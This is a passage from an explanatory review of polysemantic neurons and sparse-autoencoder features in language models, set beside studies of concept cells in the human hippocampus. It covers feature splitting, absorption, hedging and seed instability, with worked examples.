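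Neuron 271 seems to be of the second kind. It responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP places far apart, but Dreyer and colleagues think it detects triangular shapes. The observer's choice of words also matters. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 1506 as responding to white spots on dark round objects or birds' wings. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe the same neuron as responding to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and use it as an example of polysemanticity.

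The capacity account predicts that features sharing a neuron will rarely occur together, and the lipstick and boar neuron fits this prediction. Photographs in ResNet50's training set usually show one main object, so lipsticks and boars almost never appear together and can share a neuron with little interference. It is less clear that the network had too few neurons to represent them separately. The layer has 2,048 neurons, and the network sorts images into only 1,000 classes. The network may need many more features than classes, but lipsticks and boars could also have come to activate the same neuron by accident, as in Lecomte and colleagues' networks.

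### Neurons in language models

Researchers now use language models to describe the neurons of other language models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had GPT-4o describe the passages that most activated a neuron and split the descriptions into single conditions. They then embedded the conditions and clustered them by similarity. They found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

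Many of these groups are closely related. One Llama neuron has three: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns in general. An earlier automatic description listed Corvallis, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, which all have large universities. Another neuron has six groups, all concerning computer code, such as the "#" that begins a comment, the "+" that marks an added line, and unfinished snippets. The count therefore depends on how finely the method divides a subject. Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which probably respond to a wider range of inputs than average, like the highly active 6% of units in the hippocampus.

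Other neurons respond to things that are harder to connect. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly responding to one thing. It responded to quantities and periods of time, to personal experiences or opinions, and to "a" or "an" before certain nouns. One of the researchers also described a different neuron without seeing the descriptions written by Gemini, a language model. Both sets of descriptions included US presidents and special occasions, but only the researcher's included encryption, and only Gemini's included recollection.

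### How much is due to words like "bank"?

The neurons for Philip and the Philippines suggest that spelling could explain some polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They used sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word, and chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two very different meanings. They then compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

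| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

One study measured how similarly a layer's neurons activated for pairs of synonyms and for pairs in which the same word had different meanings, such as the two kinds of bank. Synonyms should produce more similar activations if neurons respond to meaning, and the same word should if they respond to spelling. In all nine models, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

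Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as a ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word only}}-M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}}-M_{\text{neither}}}$$

where each $M$ is the average similarity in one condition. If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $m$, the ratio equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$, and the word's share of the total effect is $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%. For the largest model, the average ratio of 0.45 gives a share of about 73%.

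This is partly unavoidable because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it reaches "bank" in "the bank of the river", it has not yet read "river". BERT, which uses the words on both sides, has a ratio of 0.23 in its tenth layer, half GPT-2's 0.46. A model also has to keep track of which word it has just read, whatever the word means, to continue the sentence.

These shares describe whole layers, so they don't measure the proportion of polysemantic neurons that spelling explains. Ait Hou and Hwa examined GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Among pairs of inputs that activated these neurons, about 57% shared a word. But every input contained a word with several meanings, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text, and they caution against treating it as a general rate. After they corrected the score for neurons that detect a particular word, only 6.5% of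 the flagged neurons in one layer, and 10.4% on average across layers, no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. On this evidence, words with several meanings, such as "bank", account for at least about a tenth of the neurons that seem polysemantic in GPT-2, and the rest need another explanation.

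Fewer than 1% of neurons distinguished sharply between two meanings of a word, with activations that differed by more than two standard deviations on average. To test whether these neurons matter, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced these neurons' activations in GPT-2 with average values. Replacing the activations of neurons for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons for the other meaning, the increase was only 0.55. This result is less convincing because the same procedure lowered perplexity by 0.64 when applied to randomly chosen neurons.

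### Strong and weak activations

A neuron can appear to have one meaning at high activations and several at low ones. At activations above 30 standard deviations, nearly everything that activates CLIP's Trump neuron is about Trump, so a researcher who looked only at those images would miss its weaker response to Mike Pence. Another CLIP neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Goh and colleagues labelled over 400 images that activated it and found that the strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium responses were mostly to people of African descent. Medium activations are much more common, so a name based on the strongest examples would describe only a small part of what the neuron usually responds to.

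Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*, similarly criticize descriptions based on a neuron's top five passages. For 12,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL, they instead used the 100 words or word pieces with the highest average activation.

A neuron's weak activations are harder to describe than its strong ones. Kopf and colleagues measured how well descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons predicted which new texts would activate them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best description of each neuron averaged 0.85 when they wrote it from the most activating quarter of passages, but 0.69 when they used the least activating quarter. Descriptions of randomly grouped sentences scored 0.68. Weak activations may therefore mean nothing in particular, or they may reflect too many things for a short description to cover.

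In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose that each concept has its own range of activation within a neuron. They recorded activations in several models, including Llama-3.2-3B, for labelled texts, such as news articles classed as world events, sport, business or technology. For each neuron and class of text, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activation and assigned the class the range from $\mu-\tau\sigma$ to $\mu+\tau\sigma$, where $\tau$ sets the width. If a neuron's activation averages 2 for technology articles and 4 for business articles, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $\tau=2$ gives ranges of 1 to 3 and 3 to 5.

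In neurons that responded strongly to a class, the activation ranges for different classes often overlapped little. The overlap was larger in early layers, and in GPT-2 the classes began to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. Haider and colleagues then tried to remove one class from a model by changing a neuron only when its activation fell within that class's range. Compared with switching the neuron off, this did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the model's performance on other classes.

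Separate ranges also fit the earlier calculation in which one neuron stored Aniston with a weight of 0.99 and Kudrow with 0.15. A value near 0.15 then suggests Kudrow alone, and a value near 1 suggests Aniston. But a range doesn't have to belong to a separate concept. One neuron that Haider and colleagues describe takes middling values for articles about microchips and higher values for articles about subscription plans and the Tokyo stock exchange. It might measure only how commercial an article is. The study's "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that one layer passes to the next, and its "concepts" are whole classes of text, so the results may not apply to neurons that respond to particular people or things.

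### Are one neuron's triggers more related than chance?

Individual examples can't show whether neurons in trained models favour associated things. At the response rates measured in patients, a neuron can be four times as likely to respond to an associated thing as to an unrelated one and still respond mostly to unrelated things, because there are far more of them. The lipstick and boar neuron is therefore no evidence against an association effect in models as large as the one in patients.

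Nobody appears to have run the hippocampal test on the neurons of a language model. The closest work is a check that Kopf and colleagues ran on their own method. They took 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL and 60 from Llama 3.1 8B, divided each neuron's most activating passages into five groups, and had Gemini describe each group. They then measured how similar the five descriptions were to each other, and compared this with the similarity among five randomly chosen descriptions. A neuron's own descriptions were clearly more similar than random ones in GPT-2 XL, but often hardly more similar in Llama.

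The GPT-2 XL result doesn't show that polysemantic neurons have related triggers. Kopf and colleagues made five groups for every neuron, so a neuron that responds only to units of time gets five descriptions of units of time, which raises the average. The Llama result doesn't show that triggers are unrelated either, because the descriptions were poor. They averaged 0.52, on the scale from 0.5 to 1, at predicting what activates the Llama neurons. Descriptions that Kopf and colleagues had assigned to the wrong neurons in GPT-2 XL got the same score. The check also measures similarity of meaning, so it would give Aniston and an airplane a low score even if she had starred in a film about one.

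Some measures of polysemanticity would bias a test of whether a neuron's triggers are related. *PURE* and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) both divide a neuron's examples into two groups and score the neuron as more polysemantic the less alike the groups are. A neuron that responds to two similar people would get a low score, so selecting neurons with high scores would exclude many whose triggers are related.

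### Running the hippocampal test on a language model

The test in patients compared pairs of pictures that both activated a neuron with pairs in which only one picture did. A version for language models could use the names of 1,000 people, places, films and series, which make 499,500 pairs. Unlike a patient, the model can process all of them in minutes. Each name should appear in the same 50 neutral sentences, such as "The letter was about Jennifer Aniston." Sentences from Wikipedia would be unsuitable because many about either Aniston or Kudrow mention *Friends*, and a neuron could respond to that word alone. The results of Ait Hou and Hwa are a reason to leave out pairs that share part of a name, such as Jennifer Aniston and Jennifer Lopez. Writing the names in another alphabet would help show whether a neuron responds to the person or to the spelling.

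To set a threshold, the experimenters could measure each neuron's baseline by putting invented names in the same sentences. They could then count a response when the median activation for a real name is at least five standard deviations above that baseline. They should repeat the analysis at lower thresholds, because the Trump neuron would have one trigger at a high threshold and several at a low one. In many models, a neuron can also take negative values that affect the next layer, and the experimenters should count these separately.

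The association score could again be pointwise mutual information, but calculated from the model's own training text, which is public for models such as Pythia. This would be better than the web search used for patients, because it counts exactly what the model has read. The controls would also carry over. The experimenters could compare pairs of actors only with other pairs of actors, and check whether names that are common in the training text share neurons more often. To separate association from similarity, they could borrow a method from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). That study used a regression to ask whether 46 tasks shared more neurons when they belonged to the same cognitive domain, after allowing for how similar the prompts were in meaning. The domain still made a difference. For pairs of names, the regression would be

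$$\text{overlap}_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{association}_{ij}+\beta_2\,\text{similarity}_{ij}+\beta_3\,\text{category}_{ij}+\text{error}$$

where the overlap is the number of neurons that respond to both names, and a positive $\beta_1$ would mean that associates share more neurons than their similarity and category predict.

Deciding what counts as chance is the hardest part. The experimenters could calculate $T$, the average difference in association between driving and mixed pairs across all neurons, then shuffle the names 1,000 times among others of the same category and similar frequency, recalculating $T$ each time. If $b$ of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original $T$, then $P=(b+1)/1001$. Each shuffle has to be the same for every neuron because neurons in a layer share their inputs, so 10,000 neurons provide far fewer than 10,000 independent observations.

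A low P value would still not show that the neurons differ from random directions. Related concepts often have overlapping directions, so any measurement of the layer will tend to group them. If the directions for two concepts are at an angle $\theta$, a random direction that gives a positive reading for one also does so for the other with probability $1-\theta/180°$. For Aniston and Kudrow in the earlier plane, whose directions overlap by 0.8, $\theta$ is about 37° and the probability is about 80%. For Aniston and the Eiffel Tower, whose directions are at right angles, it is 50%. Random directions therefore need the same test, with thresholds that give them as many responses as the real neurons.

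If individual neurons and random directions show an equal preference for associated concepts, association shapes the layer as a whole but has no additional effect on individual neurons. If neurons show a stronger preference than random directions, training has put associated concepts on the same neurons, as in the associative account of the hippocampus. If they show a weaker preference, training has kept associated concepts on separate neurons, as the capacity account predicts when there is enough room.

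## Do sparse autoencoders recover single concepts or associated clusters?

On the capacity account, researchers should study directions in activation space rather than individual neurons. The neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text would lie partly along several of these directions. Superposition works only when few features are active at once, so each activation should be a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposes that if a set of directions can describe every activation this way, those directions may be the model's own features. Finding such a set is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, which a sparse autoencoder solves approximately.

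Bricken and colleagues chose an approximate method partly because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so the model can probably access any features the autoencoder finds.

### What the training objective assumes

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise

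$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big]$$

This is the objective given earlier, averaged over activations, with each latent's strength $f_i(x)$ multiplied by the length of its direction, $\|d_i\|_2$. Otherwise, training could make the strengths tiny and the directions long, which would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty adds up the latents one at a time, so activating Kudrow's latent costs the same whether or not Aniston's is active. For directions of length 1, we can rewrite the penalty as

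$$\lambda\sum_i f_i=-\log\prod_i e^{-\lambda f_i}$$

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is the negative log-probability of the strengths if they are independent and exponentially distributed. Minimising the objective therefore means searching for the most probable description of an activation, assuming that features are sparse and independent. Prieto and colleagues criticise the standard theory of superposition for making the same assumption.

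Co-stars tend to appear in the same texts, so a sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by representing them with one latent. Suppose Aniston and Kudrow have directions at right angles and a text mentions both. Two separate latents, each with a strength of 1, give a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. A dictionary with spare latents may therefore include one for the pair, even if the model has no such feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions a similar example from Demian Till, in which an autoencoder learns a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

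### The Golden Gate Bridge and its neighbours

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model in early 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so most latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

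The best-known latent fires for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Its strongest activations are nearly all for references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations, including related ideas, interference between directions and flaws in the dictionary. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's activations are irrelevant to the bridge.

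The latents with directions closest to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Texts about San Francisco may well mention both the bridge and Alcatraz, so association could explain why their latents are close. The bridge and the Isle of Skye probably have little in common except that tourists visit both. Templeton and colleagues judged relatedness by inspecting the neighbourhoods and had no independent measure of association, so their examples can't show how much each kind of relation contributes to closeness.

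Two latents with similar directions are different from one latent that fires for two things. In the plane used earlier, the directions for Aniston and Kudrow overlap by 0.8, but a suitable encoder can still detect each woman without responding to the other. The Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz likewise have separate latents. By contrast, another latent in Claude fires for many famous sights, including the Golden Gate Bridge, the Sistine Chapel and the Eiffel Tower. It doesn't distinguish between them, but "tourist attraction" describes it well, so it isn't polysemantic like the neuron that fires for HTTP requests and Korean text.

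Bricken and colleagues think related features have similar directions partly because they have similar effects on what the model predicts. For example, a capital letter is likely to follow a full stop in both a legal text and a novel. These shared effects would make the features' directions similar even without the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found.

### Splitting: one latent becomes eleven

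The dictionary of 1 million latents has one for San Francisco. The dictionary of 4 million has two in its place, and the dictionary of 34 million has eleven narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen this pattern, called feature splitting, in their small model with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

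To see why this happens, suppose a dictionary has two latents for three concepts, each of which appears by itself. The unit vectors for Aniston and Kudrow have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the vector for HTTP requests is orthogonal to both. A latent halfway between the two actresses reconstructs each with a squared error of 0.1, for a total of 0.2 if the other latent represents HTTP requests. Giving Aniston her own latent and Kudrow none raises the total to 0.36, and merging Aniston with HTTP requests raises it to 1. The dictionary therefore does best with one latent for both actresses, and a third latent allows it to separate them.

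Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a large enough dictionary would reach an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise that set. If so, a broad latent such as "San Francisco" is coarse rather than wrong. But as the dictionary grows, latents merge and recombine as well as split, so the splits don't form a neat tree. One of their dictionaries contains over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, so it is hard to say where splitting should stop.

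Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how common it is. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues found that a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire), which was about 12 million in the largest dictionary. If people follow the same pattern, someone whose name appears once in 5 million tokens will probably have a latent, and someone whose name appears once in 50 million probably won't. The model may still contain information about the second person. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

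### Absorption: a general latent with gaps

Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call feature absorption (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). They asked the model Gemma-2-2B to name a word's first letter. One latent in a dictionary of 16,000 seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it did not fire for "short". A latent for that word fired instead.

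The direction of the "short" latent contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of that component as the main latent. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

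The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. Suppose a general feature is present in 25% of texts and a specific one in 5%, and the specific one never occurs without the general one. If each latent represents its own feature, both fire in 5% of texts and only the general one fires in a further 20%, so the average total strength is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. With full absorption, the specific latent reconstructs both features when they occur together and the general latent does not fire, which lowers the total to 0.25. If the penalty also counts the length of the specific latent's direction, as in Templeton and colleagues' objective, the total is 0.27. Reconstruction is perfect in every case, so training favours absorption because its penalty is lower.

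Suppose a model has a feature for *Friends*, and every text about Lisa Kudrow also activates it. The sparse autoencoder's *Friends* latent might then fire for the rest of the cast but not for her. An observer could conclude that the latent represents something narrower than the series, much as neuroscientists did when the Aniston neuron did not respond to most of the cast. In the autoencoder, however, the sparsity penalty could be why the latent doesn't fire for Kudrow.

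Partial absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In a toy model where the general feature accompanied the specific one 95% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but noticeably more weakly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders.

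### Hedging: one latent for two correlated features

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more hedging, the effect that *Feature Hedging* describes. Hedging occurs when a dictionary has a latent for one feature but none for a second, correlated feature. Training then mixes some of the second feature into the latent, because this lowers the squared error.

Suppose that 25% of texts mention Aniston, that a fifth of those also mention Kudrow, and that no other texts mention Kudrow. The directions representing the two women are at right angles, and the autoencoder has only one latent for both. If the latent points exactly at Aniston, it leaves out Kudrow whenever she appears, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting it towards Kudrow, so that its Kudrow component is about a quarter of its Aniston component, lowers the error to 0.038. The tilted latent reconstructs texts that mention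 only Aniston with a slight error, but it reconstructs texts that mention both women more accurately. Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent autoencoder on features with these frequencies and also found a proportion of about a quarter.

They then changed how often the second feature occurred without the first:

| Second feature present, when the first is present | Second feature present, when the first is absent | What the single latent learned |
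|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Only the first feature |
| 20% | 0% | The first, plus some of the second |
| 20% | 10% | The same mixture under a weak penalty, only the first under a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | The first, minus some of the second |

An autoencoder with two latents recovered both features exactly in the last two cases, even though the features were still correlated, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

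Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. They compared this with movement along random directions and with movement in a copy of the dictionary trained further without new latents. The old latents moved much more in dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents than in wider ones, but even with 65,536 the measure did not reach zero. The small values in wide dictionaries are weaker evidence of hedging than the trend is, because old latents might have other reasons to move more along directions that matter in the data than along random ones.

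In one case, a single latent added to a sparse autoencoder came to represent the scripts that set a web page's style. Of the old latents, the one that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link such scripts. The attribute and the scripts occur together in the text, so the old latent had probably been representing the scripts too before the new one was added.

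### The model's association or the dictionary's?

A latent that fires for both Aniston and Kudrow may reflect an association in the model, which might represent both women with one direction or have a feature for *Friends*. But the model might also represent them separately, and the dictionary might have only one latent for both. The hedging calculation resembles the earlier one in which a network with a single neuron merged two co-stars, except that here the dictionary has too few latents. Narrow dictionaries can therefore contain latents for associated things that the model represents separately, so such latents are poor evidence for the associative account.

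Similar directions are somewhat better evidence, because the dictionary has already given each concept its own latent. Absorption can still exaggerate the overlap. Suppose the model represents Alcatraz, the bridge and San Francisco at right angles, and the latents for both landmarks fully absorb San Francisco. Each latent's direction is then an equal mixture of the model's directions for the landmark and the city, so the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The model does represent the city the landmarks share, but its own directions for the two landmarks don't overlap.

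Several checks could help to show where a mixture comes from:

| Check | If the dictionary merged the two women | If the model merged them |
|---|---|---|
| Add latents and continue training | Kudrow gets her own latent, and the old one loses her component | The old latent still fires for both |
| Train a classifier on the model's activations for texts that mention only one of them | It distinguishes them | It can't distinguish them |
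| Retrain the dictionary on texts in which they occur independently | The mixture shrinks or disappears | The mixture remains |
| Retrain on the original texts with a new random seed | The mixture probably returns | The mixture returns |

The first check may need a very large dictionary if mentions of Kudrow are rare, and adding latents also increases absorption. The classifier takes less compute. Chanin and colleagues used one in their absorption study to find words whose first letter could be read from the model's activations even though the dictionary's letter latents had missed it.

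*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features always occur together, no method trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The experimenters would therefore need decorrelated data, with texts that mention Aniston alone, Kudrow alone, both and neither, in proportions that make the two independent. However, a text about Aniston alone may still activate the model's direction for Kudrow if the model uses one woman to predict the other. The mixture could then remain after retraining even though the classifier could distinguish the women. That result would suggest that the model associates the two concepts but still represents them separately.

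### Do different dictionaries agree?

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so another way to test a dictionary is to train it again with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this while keeping the model, the data and the data order the same. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average similarity, matching once by reading direction and once by writing direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

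Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, and only 30% of their 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger autoencoders and higher with longer training.

Bricken and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2023. They trained two small language models from different seeds and a dictionary of 4,096 latents for each. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its closest match in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However, they used a smaller dictionary and compared activations rather than directions. Paulo and Belrose found better agreement with the sparsity penalty described above than with the newer TopK method, which keeps only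 a fixed number of the strongest latents. They cite earlier work that found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 using smaller dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty.

A latent can have a clear meaning without reappearing when the autoencoder is trained with a different random seed. One Pythia latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match from another seed responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

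Agreement across seeds is also limited evidence, because hedging lowers the error whatever the starting weights. Every dictionary of the same width could therefore mix Aniston and Kudrow in the same way. Although a mixture that appears under only one seed is probably an accident of training, one that appears under every seed could come from either the model or the shortage of latents.

Sparse autoencoders were still unstable across seeds in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the method's failure modes, along with absorption and splitting. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

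### Dictionaries that allow for related features

TopK autoencoders allow a fixed number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, but training can still favor merging correlated concepts. If two concepts often occur together, representing them with one latent leaves room for another active latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these autoencoders too.

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed for concepts that form a hierarchy. In one version, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on up to 32,768. A general latent in the first group can't stay inactive on cases that more specific latents cover, because the specific ones aren't available to that group. This reduces absorption, but the first group is in effect a very narrow dictionary, so it suffers from hedging.

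In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight on the smaller dictionaries' losses could balance them. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, each present 15% of the time when the general one was, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features had different frequencies (2%, 20% and 50%), no single weight worked for all three. On Gemma-2-2B, an intermediate weight beat both standard dictionaries and ordinary matryoshka ones on several benchmarks, though not all.

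Another approach is to train a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. According to the absorption study, Bussmann and others used this method to split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So even a latent for one person can be a cluster of more general properties.

None of these methods represents an association between two particular things, such as two co-stars. An autoencoder could do so by reducing the penalty on Kudrow's latent whenever Aniston's is active, which would reduce the benefit of using one latent for both women. But it would also make the autoencoder more likely to activate Kudrow's latent on texts that mention only Aniston.

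## Is the hippocampus a good model for a language model?

The associative account comes from recordings in a part of the brain that people need to remember events. Nobody designed language models for that job, so an explanation of hippocampal neurons may not carry over to a model's units. The neurons and the units also obviously differ in where their associations come from.

### One life or a billion pages

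A patient's associations come from their own experience, and can form after a single event. In Ison and colleagues' experiment, a neuron began responding to the Eiffel Tower after the patient saw a single picture of a relative standing there. Sleep may help preserve such links. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes recordings of 1,415 neurons in patients who had learned a story. Neurons that responded to the story's concepts fired together again during deep sleep, at intervals short enough to change the connections between them.

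A language model learns its associations from a huge number of texts. Suppose 10 million pages mention the Eiffel Tower and one of them also mentions the patient's cousin. Training on that one page barely changes how the model represents the tower. It could have a larger effect on how the model represents the cousin, if only three pages mention him. But toy networks often fail to represent features that rare, and a language model may not represent him separately.

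A model can still link two things after a single mention, without any change to its weights. If a prompt states that the cousin lives beside the Eiffel Tower, the model can use this fact several pages later because it has access to the earlier words. The link is lost once the prompt is gone. The patient's new association appeared in the neuron's response to the tower by itself, whereas the model's link exists only in the activations for one text, so an average over many texts will miss it.

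For celebrities, the associations found in text largely agree with those a patient has formed. De Falco and colleagues' web-based association scores, for example, agreed with most patients' own ratings. The comparison between hippocampus and model is weakest for a patient's relatives, or for the two researchers who activated the same neuron because both had worked with that patient.

### Arbitrary links and ordered categories

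Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the hippocampus and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, store different kinds of association. The hippocampus supports memories of events by quickly forming sparse, arbitrary links, such as the link between a friend and the café where you met. The neocortex supports general knowledge by holding ordered, hierarchical associations, in which apples and bananas are fruit, and fruit and steak are food. A child who learns at school that Paris is the capital of France may at first remember the classroom and the teacher's voice, but years later will remember only the fact.

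Studies of brain damage suggest that memory for events and knowledge of concepts depend partly on different brain regions. A patient known as H.M. could not form new memories of events after surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, but he performed about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but not where it was or who came. People with semantic dementia, which damages the front of the temporal lobe, lose their knowledge of concepts while their memory for events stays relatively intact.

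On this division, a trained language model is more like the neocortex. It can state that Paris is the capital of France without any record of the pages it learned this from. Nava and Wyart also found a hierarchy of categories in Gemma 2B's vectors. Knowledge builds up similarly in both. Arruda and Quian Quiroga suggest that when the hippocampus reactivates overlapping memories, their common elements grow stronger and gradually pass to the neocortex. Training on many texts likewise strengthens what the texts share.

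But an association can be arbitrary without being personal. No ordinary category contains both Leslie Nielsen and airplanes, but anyone can learn the link by reading about *Airplane!*, the film he starred in, and so can a model. The CLIP neuron for morning also crosses categories, since it responds to breakfast. A model can therefore learn its associations slowly, as the neocortex does, and still end up with many that don't follow a hierarchy.

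The division isn't clean in the brain either. De Falco and colleagues' web scores, which contain nothing about a patient's life, predicted which pictures made the same neuron fire. As examples of ordered knowledge, Arruda and Quian Quiroga give a neuron in the parahippocampal cortex that fired to five places, including a house and the Golden Gate Bridge, and a neuron elsewhere that fired to faces. The first neuron also fired to a horse running on grass, and they suggest it may have been responding to the outdoor scene. These neurons are evidence for categories, but a response to one category doesn't show that there is a hierarchy. Single-neuron recordings are scarce in the front of the temporal lobe, where the theory places the most abstract concepts.

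### The same person in two stories

Concept cells also seem to differ from a transformer in how they handle context. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, nine patients learned four short stories per session, usually two about each of two people. Each story had a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator runs into Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls at Christmas, and Chan compliments the narrator's shirt. The patients went through the stories 10 to 15 times and retold them when shown a picture representing the time, such as Christmas.

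Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people (or places, in some sessions) than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories. The researchers could follow 22 of these units while the patients retold the stories, and none of the 22 responded differently between the two stories. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, and chance was 50% for both.

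One unit in 33 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%. A session also had only about 35 units on average, so the hippocampus may hold information about the story that the decoder missed. The patients did retell the right stories, so their brains must have distinguished them somehow. The researchers suggest that the person's assembly fires in both stories, along with a different assembly for each place.

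In 2026, Bausch and colleagues reported evidence for a similar arrangement in 3,109 neurons from 16 patients. As in their earlier study, the patients read a question such as "Bigger?" and compared two pictures. The question served as the context. With four pictures and five questions per session, the researchers could test whether a neuron's firing depended on the picture, the question or a particular combination of them:

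| What the firing depended on | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 597 | Fired to a biscuit, whatever the question |
| Question | 200 | Fired to every picture after "Older?" |
| Combination | 50 | Fired to a train only after "Brighter?" |

The groups overlap, with 73 of the 597 picture neurons (12%) also varying with the question. One of these always responded to a hamburger, but responded most when the question was which item the patient had last seen in real life. The 12% share is within the range the story experiment allows.

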